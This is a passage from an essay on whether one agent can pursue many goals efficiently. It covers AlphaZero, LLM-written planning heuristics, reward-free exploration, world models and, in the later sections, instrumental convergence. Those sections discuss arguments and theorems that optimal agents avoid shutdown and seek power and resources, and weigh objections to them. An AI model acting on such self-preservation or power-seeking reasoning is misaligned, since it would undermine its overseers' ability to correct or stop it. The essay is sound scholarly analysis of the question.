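Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined using extensive knowledge of their games. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero relied much more on its heuristic to choose what to examine. The exact margin is hard to interpret because the two ran on different kinds of hardware.

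The training times look short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Learning chess would have taken a single chip about five years, and learning Go almost twenty.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Its procedure is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game (chess, shogi and Go), and a network trained on chess does not work as a heuristic for shogi. They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They also supplied a grid-shaped description of each board, a maximum game length for chess and shogi, and perfect knowledge of the rules, which let the program simulate any move and score any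 finished game with very little computation.

A new objective can require new training even in a familiar game. Suppose someone wanted AlphaZero to get as many pawns as possible to the far side of the chessboard and didn't care who won. The rules would be the same, but the network's estimates would still be about winning.

DreamerV3 also has to learn how its world works. It builds a world model from experience and practises on the model's predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 tasks with the same hyperparameters, which are settings people often adjust for each task, such as how fast the network changes. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch.

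Fixed hyperparameters save people the work of tuning, but the program still has to practise each task, and people still have to provide an environment and a reward for it. The paper leaves learning a single world model for all domains to future research.

### Having a language model write the heuristic

A language model can write a heuristic once, as ordinary code, that a planner can then use on any problem in the domain, so the model doesn't have to solve each planning problem itself.

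Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave an LLM the PDDL file for a domain, two sample problems, and heuristics for two other domains. They asked it for a new heuristic 25 times, ran each candidate on 99 training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. The table compares the heuristics DeepSeek-R1 wrote against FF's estimate, using the same simple planner for both, on 90 new, mostly larger problems per domain.

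| Domain | FF's estimate | Written by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 |
| Total (of 720) | 243 | 373 |

In Spanner, the model's heuristic assigns each loose nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty for any nut without one. It therefore accounts for spanners breaking after one use, which FF's estimate ignores. Planners written in C++, which runs much faster than this simple planner's Python, solved at most 324 problems with standard heuristics. A system trained on each domain solved 371.

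DeepSeek-R1's answers cost about 77 cents per domain. That price doesn't include the computing needed to test them, which can take up to 206 hours of processor time for 25 candidates on 99 problems, with a limit of five minutes per run.

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) reduced this cost by telling the model how its heuristic had failed. They looked for heuristics that would lead a hill climb all the way to the goal. This requires that, from every position before the goal that the climb can reach by lowering the estimate, some further step lowers it again. A program checks this on the training problems and stops at the first failure. It then shows the model the position where the climb got stuck and the estimates for the positions one step away, and the model writes a new heuristic.

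On average, this took 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25, and less than 11 minutes of checking. Sokoban and Floortile were the hardest, averaging nine and eight attempts. The paper reports that the resulting heuristics solved more test problems by hill climbing alone than the earlier method did. It also claims to have cut checking time more than a thousandfold, but it compares against 206 hours, the most the earlier method could have used, so the real saving is smaller.

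The improvement is similar to that of moving from black-box search to search that uses more than a score. A counterexample shows where a heuristic failed, while the score shows only how many problems it failed on. But the method needs a property that a program can check, and people had to choose the one used here.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar idea to programs in general. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model repeatedly alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve, for example, to prove new results about how hard it is to approximate a version of the maximum cut problem with several zones.

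The user typically supplies the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns a way of computing on encrypted data, reports that a programmer also provides instructions and initial code. Writing a good evaluator can take the most effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For those objectives, developing a new heuristic took mostly human effort, which processor time doesn't measure.

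Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), language-model agents rewrote SAT solvers and tested them on formulas from the 2024 competition. The best rewritten solvers outperformed the leading human-made solvers on the 2025 formulas in the paper's own tests. *DaSAThco* (2025) adds a selector that, like SATzilla's, learns to choose a heuristic based on a formula's features, in this case from a set written by the language model. It reports that the system also works well on kinds of formula outside its training set.

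SAT suits these methods unusually well because a program can quickly check a proposed solution to a formula, and thousands of old competition formulas are available for training.

### When a heuristic repays its cost

Let F be the cost of making a heuristic, g the cost of solving one problem without it, and s the cost of solving one with it. Making the heuristic pays off if the number of problems, Q, is more than

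F / (g − s).

The published averages imply that running all seven of SATzilla's solvers on all the formulas took about 290 days of processor time. SATzilla saves 230 seconds per formula, so it makes up that time after about 110,000 formulas. This overstates the extra computation, because finding the single best solver would also require many of those runs.

In planning, suppose a general planner takes 30 minutes per problem and a planner with a heuristic made for the domain takes one. Picking the best of 25 candidate heuristics takes up to 206 hours, which the faster planner would save within 427 problems. Checking for counterexamples takes under 11 minutes, which it would save on the first problem. Neither figure includes the language model's own computing or the computing used to train it, which is shared across all its uses.

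The same quantities show how far a planner that makes its own heuristics falls short of a specialist that already has them. The planner spends F/Q + s per problem and the specialist spends s, so the planner's factor is

1 + F / (Q · s).

A planner that spends 11 minutes making a heuristic and one minute per problem using it takes 12 times as long as a specialist that already has its heuristic if there is one problem to solve, and 1.1 times as long if there are 110. If making the heuristic takes 206 hours, the factor for a single problem is over 12,000. Whether such a planner is efficient under the single-planner reading can therefore depend on how often an objective recurs. Much of the gap disappears if we also count the time the specialist spent making its heuristic.

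Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, study the same trade-off formally. They compare the cost of one solver chosen in advance for every kind of problem with the cost when someone can choose a different solver for each kind. This is the same difference in order that separates the single-planner reading from the per-goal reading. Their learner is in between, because it sees m sample problems of one kind before it chooses. They prove that it can get within

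B · √((l + 1) · ln 2 / (2m))

of the cost of choosing with full knowledge of the kind, where B is the longest possible running time and l is the maximum length of a solver in bits.

For solvers of up to 1,000 bits, bringing this gap down to a tenth of B takes about 35,000 samples. The experiments used 64 training problems per kind, for which the formula gives a gap of more than twice B and so guarantees nothing. The good results probably owe more to the language model's prior knowledge of how to write solvers. The theorem also doesn't count the computation needed to find the best solver among roughly 2^1001 candidates, and that computation makes Levin search impractical.

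In the experiments, a language model studied the samples, guessed what they had in common, and wrote a solver based on that guess. On one problem from PACE, an algorithm competition, the solvers ran 75 to 125 times faster than the competition programs, and on another more than 34,000 times faster. But the solutions were somewhat worse, and the times don't include the work of writing the solvers.

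Even an objective that comes up once can justify a new heuristic if the agent can develop it on easier problems. Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld problems with at most 29 blocks for training and up to 488 for testing. If a general planner would take years on the large problem, an afternoon of practice on small ones is short by comparison.

### Objectives that allow only one attempt

AlphaZero could practise chess 44 million times because losing did no harm and the result of each game was known immediately. Some objectives allow only one attempt, such as landing the only available probe on a particular moon. Others allow many attempts, but the results come too late. Finding the school curriculum that makes people happiest at sixty means waiting about fifty years for each score, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the wait.

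Practice can still help with these objectives. AlphaZero also had a single attempt at each game against Stockfish, and most of the positions had probably never come up in training, but it did well because its practice games were similar enough. An agent with one probe may be able to practise on other moons, or on parts of the task, such as firing the engine on a test stand. It can also sometimes check a plan without carrying it out, as engineers do when they calculate whether a bridge will hold.

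An agent that can't practise the real task has to practise in a simulator, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent must land on the moon, and ten of its 1,000 possible landing plans would work. The simulator passes all ten, but it has the moon's surface slightly wrong, so it also passes 5% of the other 990. The agent can't tell these roughly 60 plans apart, so if it picks one, it has about a one in six chance of landing safely. That is much better than the one in a hundred chance it would have without the simulator, but more practice there won't improve its chances until it learns more about the moon.

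## How far can one model of the world serve many objectives?

An agent could use the same accurate simulator of the moon's surface to land a probe with the least fuel, to land it as near as possible to a crater, or to crash it on purpose. This works because where the probe ends up under a given policy doesn't depend on the objective. In the formula for the two-part agent, the world model P(o | π) doesn't contain the objective U.

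An agent that learns how the world works can use that knowledge for many goals, but it still has to gather the knowledge without knowing what it will need, turn it into plans, and fit it into a limited memory.

### Exploring before the goal is known

A goal helps an agent decide what to learn. Someone who only wants to get to work needs to know a few roads, while someone who might be sent anywhere needs to know the whole city. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much more experience an agent needs when it must prepare for any goal.

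The agent moves among S states in episodes of H steps, choosing one of A actions at each step. It first explores without any rewards. It then receives a rule that assigns each state and action a reward between 0 and 1, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible. Without exploring further, the agent must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

Jin and colleagues prove that any method that can do this for every reward rule needs at least on the order of

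S²AH² / ε²

episodes. An agent that knows its reward rule from the start needs only about SAH²/ε². With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten steps and an ε of 0.2, the formulas give 25 billion and 25 million episodes. At one episode a second, that is about 800 years or about ten months. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the gap grows in proportion to the number of states.

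The extra factor of S comes from having to learn in detail where each action leads. Suppose an action leads to any of 1,000 states with equal probability, but the agent doesn't know this. If it knows in advance which states are good, it only has to estimate how often the action leads to one of them. By a standard statistical bound, 738 tries are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% probability, however many states there are. But after 738 tries, about 478 of the states will never have come up. If someone then makes those states the goal, the agent will estimate from its records that the chance of success is zero, when it is really about 48%.

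People rarely choose goals to exploit the gaps in an agent's experience. If someone writes down a million possible goals before the agent starts, the same 3,501 tries are enough for all of them, because the number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. By the same bound, about 139,000 tries are enough for all 2^1,000 possible sets of good states.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for whole environments. Their algorithm's only reward while exploring is a bonus for rarely tried actions. For N goals, it needs at most about log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² episodes, so the number of states is no longer squared. Learning the goals one after another would take N times as many episodes as learning one.

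*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) improves on this. Its method needs about SAH³/ε² episodes when ε is small and the number of possible goals is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method could do better in the worst case, even for a single goal known in advance.

These results favor the single-planner reading, because an agent can only have goals that it can store. Fewer than 2^101 goals have descriptions of up to 100 bits, and the natural logarithm of 2^101 is about 70. Preparing for all of these goals therefore raises Zhang and colleagues' bound by a factor of at most about 70, regardless of how many states the world has.

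However, even one factor of S is far too much in a realistic world, where 300 yes-or-no facts already give 2 × 10^90 states. The agent has to generalise from the states it has seen, and whether it can do so for every goal depends on what kind of regularity the world has. According to *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), if the world behaves like a weighted mixture of d known models, the number of episodes depends on d instead of S. But the paper also includes a proof that if the agent can assume only that the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, exploring without a goal can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

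### Preparing plans in advance

An agent that has learned a model must still plan for each new goal. Successor features let it do some of this planning before it knows the goal.

Suppose a guard follows a fixed route through rooms A, B and C, in that order, over and over, and each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Starting in A, the guard's discounted visits to A add up to 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ... = 8/7. The totals for B and C are 4/7 and 2/7. These totals, called the successor representation, don't depend on the reward. If each visit to C is worth 7 points and the other rooms are worth nothing, the walk is worth 7 × 2/7 = 2. If visits to B are worth 7 and visits to C are worth 14, it is worth 4 + 4 = 8. For any other reward per room, computing the walk's value takes only three multiplications and a sum.

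Successor features replace visits to individual states with totals of a few measured quantities. A delivery robot might keep track of parcels delivered, battery used and people disturbed. For each policy it has stored, it learns the expected discounted totals ψ(s, a) that follow from taking action a in state s. If a new goal gives these quantities the weights w, the value of the action under that policy is

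Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

The robot evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this method and proved a version of the intuition that an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one.

The method has two main limits. First, it is exact only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a robot whose features track parcels, battery and people cannot express the goal of arranging parcels alphabetically. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to tasks that the features don't fully capture. Second, the method depends on the robot's stored policies. If none of them ever goes upstairs, they all have a value of zero for a reward available only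 there, so they don't help the robot find it.

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to loosen both limits. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim as near-optimal behaviour for a new reward without further training, planning or substantial computation. It excludes planning because planning creates behaviour that the agent hasn't already stored. A zero-shot agent therefore has to retrieve from memory what a planner would work out after receiving the goal.

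In the forward-backward method, an agent learns two networks that each produce a list of d numbers. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the forward list summarises where the agent is likely to go from a state under a particular policy, and the backward list summarises the possible routes into a state. Multiplying the two lists estimates how much time the agent will spend in the state the backward list describes. Given a reward function, the agent averages the backward lists of recorded states, weighted by their rewards, and uses the resulting d numbers to select a policy.

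This method learns its own features, whereas earlier methods needed a separate procedure to learn them, according to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It has outperformed methods based on successor features in a wider range of settings, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But its performance drops when training data are scarce or lack variety, a problem that a more conservative version is designed to correct.

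The short list of numbers also limits which goals the agent can tell apart. In a world of 1,000 states, a reward rule assigns one number to each state. If d is 50, the agent reduces these 1,000 numbers to 50 by a weighted average. By linear algebra, at least 950 independent changes to the reward leave those 50 numbers the same, so they don't affect the agent's behavior. That may be harmless if people rarely want goals that differ only in these ways, but it is a serious limit on serving every goal.

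Recent work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search for a better policy among those the agent has stored, instead of using the first one selected. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) covers objectives that aren't simple sums of rewards, which would include visiting every room equally often.

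*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes other researchers' approaches, which include learning a general world model to plan with and training an agent on random rewards so that it learns to interpret new ones. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the space of possible rewards is vast, so training on random rewards succeeds only to the extent that they cover the goals that come up later. The need for a bias therefore applies to goals as well as environments.

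### Competence at many goals implies a model

A model of the world helps an agent pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent competent at enough goals has learned enough to predict the world, even if no one built a model into it. This includes an agent that seems to rely on a large collection of habits. The paper uses the test of competence described earlier, with a failure rate δ and goals of up to n subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

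The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lift button works 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it 100 times and have it work either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent should choose "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 90" when k is 90, and it will switch somewhere near 70. An observer who tries every k can therefore estimate the button's reliability without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives a complete model.

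If an action really leads to a certain result with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.07. If the agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the optimal success rate, the limit rises to 0.2. Extending this weaker guarantee to goals with 10,001 subgoals lowers the limit to 0.02. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if its guarantee covers long enough goals.

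The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. To choose between two buttons, such an agent has to know which one works more often, but not how often either works.

The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the effects of actions don't change over time, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

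The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is harder to satisfy. When the theorem was tested in a random world with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still quite accurate on average, and their errors shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions only from the current state and goal can't keep any fixed guarantee for goals of unlimited length. Intuitively, small losses multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as the optimum on each of 500 subgoals could end up with only 0.7% of the optimal success rate for the whole series. The proof doesn't rule out a guarantee for goals up to a certain length.

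Lu and colleagues propose checking the agent's knowledge one action at a time. Success on a website may depend on a few steps, such as logging in, while mistakes about other pages do no harm. Their procedure requires the true probability as an input, so it can check whether the agent knows established facts but can't discover new ones.

### The rules of Go

*General agents contain world models* says that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. This is true if computation is unlimited. The rules of Go determine the effect of every move, so a beginner who knows them has a perfect model of the board, but will still lose to almost anyone who has practised. AlphaZero also started with the rules and still needed millions of practice games.

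The rules alone determine the best move against a perfect opponent, but nobody can compute it for a full-sized board. This is the main obstacle, though the opponent's moves also can't be predicted from the rules.

An agent with a model of a small world can easily work out the best way to act in it. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, it can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state. For each goal, this takes 100 million multiplications (10 steps × 1,000 states × 10 actions × 1,000 possible next states), or about a second on a laptop. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many for this method.

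A shared model therefore lets an agent practise a new goal without real attempts, but it doesn't necessarily save computation, because the practice itself takes computation. AlphaZero, for example, has to retrain for a new objective in the same game. The single-planner reading depends on how much of this further work different goals can share. The theorem about general agents doesn't settle that question, because it shows that competence at many goals requires a model, not that a model is enough.

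### What a bounded agent leaves out

Few parts of the world have rules as short as those of Go, so an agent with limited capacity has to choose what its model includes. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that such an agent should model only what it needs to estimate the value of its options. Two models are equivalent for a given set of policies and estimates of each state's value if the agent gets the same result from either model when it updates any of those estimates by looking one step ahead under any of those policies. Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model instead of starting with the rules.

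A model can be much smaller if it keeps only the facts relevant to one objective. A world of 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 states, but if only eight of those facts affect deliveries, a delivery robot's model needs just 256. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes ignoring the other facts as an advantage over older methods, which may spend effort on irrelevant details. The drawback, as Beren noted, is that the agent can't recover those facts if its goal changes.

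The more goals an agent's model must serve, the less it can leave out. If a value estimate assigns 1 to one state and 0 to every other, the expected value one step ahead is the probability of reaching that state next. Two models that give the same expected values for every such estimate must therefore give the same transition probabilities, so a model that serves all possible goals can't leave anything out.

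An agent's goals also affect what it experiences. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent exploring for one task may neglect regions that matter only for other tasks. A delivery robot with a large memory may still have no information about the roof, because its deliveries have never taken it there.

Even the agents covered by the theorem about general agents can be badly wrong about rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be nearly five in a thousand. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet its guarantee. This hardly matters for most goals, but it matters a great deal for running a nuclear power station for forty years without an accident.

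The agent may also lack knowledge it would need if its environment changed. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of two quantities that always change together. An agent can be optimal for every goal in its present environment without knowing which of the two causes the other. If someone then disconnects them, its model may give wrong predictions for any goal that involves either.

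Designers can make a model less dependent on any particular goal by training it to predict observations, whether or not they affect a reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) nonetheless says that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its intended purpose. The properties a predictive model captures still depend on its data. Millions of hours of video from cars could teach a model a lot about roads, which would help with many goals, but very little about the sewers underneath them.

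## Do shared subgoals make competence independent of the final goal?

Plans for very different goals often begin with the same steps, such as learning how things work, getting resources and avoiding damage. For example, a good model of a city's roads, a working van and some money help an agent deliver parcels, sell ice cream or chase thieves. If these shared steps make up most of the work, an agent that is good at them needs little skill specific to its goal.

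### The argument from common means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems will probably have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't calculate them when it is off.

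Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to predict what an AI with unknown goals would do. The thesis supports a conclusion about competence only if the subgoals require roughly the same skills whatever the final goal is, and if achieving them leaves little else to do to reach that goal.

Arbital defends something close to the first step by answering the objection that a paperclip maximiser would fall behind more curious agents because it would look only at paperclips and ignore electromagnetism. A critic who says this must think that studying electromagnetism eventually leads to more paperclips. An agent that understands this as well as the critic does will study electromagnetism for that reason, so it won't fall behind for lack of curiosity.

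This reply is convincing if the agent can judge which research will be useful. A bounded agent often can't, and a curious agent has the advantage of not needing to. But the paperclip maximiser could notice that curiosity has usually been useful in the past and follow the same habit. Unlike the curious agent, it would also have a reason to stop when the habit no longer helped.

Bostrom acknowledges that the subgoals aren't always worth pursuing. For example, an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. He also cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

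### A junction with four places to end up

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about shared subgoals. It applies to worlds with finitely many states, where the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

In a small example, a robot stands at a junction. The left door leads to a cupboard, where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a corridor with a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and the robot can settle in any of the three. A goal gives each of these four end states a score. The robot aims to maximize its long-run average score, so only the place where it ends up matters.

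Assigning four different scores to the four end states gives 24 possible goals. The cupboard has the highest score in six of them and one of the rooms has it in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the goals.

We can also show without counting that at least as many goals favour the right door as the left. Swapping the cupboard's score with the kitchen's turns any goal that favours the cupboard into one that favours the kitchen, and two different goals never become the same goal after the swap.

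The theorem extends this argument to worlds with chance events and to agents that keep moving between states instead of settling in one. It has two conditions:

- Some swap of states must turn every long-run pattern of behaviour available in the smaller branch into one that is available in the larger branch.
- The states involved in those patterns must not appear in any of the agent's other worthwhile long-run options.

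If both hold, then for any goal, at least as many reshufflings of its scores make the larger branch optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

They also define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best available score averages 1/2 in the cupboard and 3/4 in the corridor.

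The result depends on the agent being patient. If the robot cared only about the next state, it would compare the cupboard with the corridor, and each would score higher in half of the reshufflings. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient, optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

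### Keeping options open and choosing among them

The theorem concerns optimal behaviour and does not account for the computation needed to find it. Turner and colleagues say that computing an optimal policy is hard for even one reward function, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they are better than any human's.

Suppose the corridor has a million rooms instead of three. The right door is then optimal for all but about one in a million goals. But if the robot has to look into a room to find out its score, and has time to look into only three before settling in the best of them, it does better than it would in the cupboard for only three quarters of the goals, the same as if the corridor had three rooms. If it has to settle in the first room it enters, it does better for only half.

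The extra rooms help the robot only as far as it can search them. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a robot that has to open doors to learn the rooms' scores does equally well in any order, averaged over all the ways of reshuffling a goal's scores among the rooms. A robot that knows it wants the room with the piano, and has a floor plan that shows the piano, can walk straight there. Almost any goal would give both robots the same good reason to take the right-hand door, but how well they do after that depends on what they know about their particular goal.

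### Objections to the counting

The count of 18 goals against six depends on how finely someone describes the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the robot's cupboard offered ten different dreams, there would be 13 end states, and the left door would be optimal for 10/13 (77%) of the reshufflings.

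Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could keep an agent out of trouble by offering it a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would choose. The second answer seems right, since few goals people would write down distinguish between one dream and another. But then the theorem is informative only if someone has already decided which differences between outcomes matter to an agent's goals.

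Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on a reshuffled version of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could hardly have had those two numbers swapped. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The objection is strong against predictions about the AI systems that people will build, but it has less force here, because the orthogonality thesis covers more or less any goal, including those that no designer would choose and no training process is likely to produce.

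### When a useful thing isn't worth pursuing

Wealth would help most people with most of their goals, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses this example to distinguish what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Trying to get rich takes time and may fail, and someone might prefer to spend that time on something else. Thorstad draws a similar distinction, adding that people who could use the money from a bank robbery also care about other things.

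Whether a subgoal is worth pursuing for a particular goal affects an agent's competence as well as its motives. If it isn't worth pursuing, skill at that subgoal doesn't improve the agent's performance on the goal.

Gallow then calculates what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and finds three biases. The agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires and that give it more choices later. A bias towards one of n choices means only that the agent has a better than 1 in n chance of picking it. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Even goal preservation is disputed, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents needn't tend to preserve their goals.

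The bias towards having more choices agrees with the result of Turner and colleagues. The disagreement is about whether resources and technology reliably provide choices worth having. Gallow points out that more choices take longer to consider, which was the robot's problem with a million rooms. Someone objected that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow wasn't confident what random desires would favour in the case described, and noted that it matters whether the agent commits to a complete plan at the start or chooses afresh at each step.

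Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Roughly, one account says that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, and another says that it must bring the world closer to what the goal describes. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal.

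The argument about competence doesn't depend on that claim, because an agent that wants to bake bread needs an oven but not a galaxy's worth of resources. Sharadin draws a closer comparison, to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods" that people would want whatever their plans in life.

### Different goals want different kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea with fewer assumptions about the world. In the paper's model, an agent's position determines which lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

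If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. An agent that gains information without giving anything up loses no options, because it can always ignore what it learns. So knowledge is plausibly a shared subgoal, at least in such cases. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible end.

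Most real choices give an agent some possibilities and take away others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. The proof uses a choice between two abilities. With four possible outcomes, one ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

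| Agent | Chance of satisfaction if it rules one out | Chance of satisfaction if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one of the four | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy wants protection from the worst case, while one whose goal is hard to satisfy wants the power to bring about one of a few specific outcomes. Tarsney adds that this difference matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because such power would serve almost every goal. In a world with many agents, where none can hope for that, an agent will often face choices that the ranking doesn't cover.

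### How much work is left for each goal?

Suppose the best specialist for some goal spends a share a of its effort on subgoals that other goals have in common, and a general planner is equally good at those. On everything else, the general planner needs k times as much effort as the specialist. Overall, it needs

a + (1 − a) · k

times as much. If k is 10, the result is 1.9 when 90% of the work is shared and 1.09 when 99% is shared. But in the rail network, the planner with the wrong table of distances was about four billion times slower than the right specialist. With k at four billion, sharing 99% of the work still leaves the general planner 40 million times worse. Shared subgoals can make up for being clumsy at the last step, but not for being lost.

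Shared subgoals also overlap less than their names suggest. "Gain knowledge" means number theory for an agent that calculates pi and metallurgy for one that makes paperclips. Getting money varies less between agents, and an agent that has money can often buy the skill it lacks. That can greatly reduce k, provided someone has the skill and is willing to sell it.

The argument works best for goals that reward scale. Suppose two agents double their factories every five years for fifty years and then use them all to make paperclips. If one agent's machines use twice as much wire and energy per clip, it can match the other's output by growing for another five years. If they use a thousand times as much, it needs about ten more doublings, or fifty years. It can also improve its machines during that time. Once growth stops, perhaps because all the iron is in use, an agent whose machines waste half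 their wire makes half as many clips as one whose machines waste none, and its skill at growing no longer helps.

Some goals can't be postponed while the agent grows. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* rejects the idea that shared subgoals are tools attached to arbitrary final ends, and that objection has some force when agents compete. An agent that reinvests everything might grow by 20% a year, while one that has to keep a garden alive grows by 18%. After fifty years the first is about 2.3 times as rich. A paperclip maximiser can avoid this loss by making no paperclips until the end, but the gardener has to tend the garden throughout.

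Agents with local goals gain less from operating at a large scale. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to gather resources from far beyond it, which it could use to build stronger defences and to run computers that work out better uses for the planet. This argument assumes that expansion takes very few resources, and he accepts that agents without the necessary technology may often find it not worthwhile. For an ordinary gardener, most of the work is learning about one plot of soil, and details such as where the ground stays wet don't help in other gardens, although botany does.

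An agent with a brief goal may have no time for subgoals. In Gallow's example, an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and any time it spends improving itself or hoarding resources keeps you waiting. It can still use what it learned before the errand, such as where the shop is. So general competence helps with brief goals only if the agent already has it.

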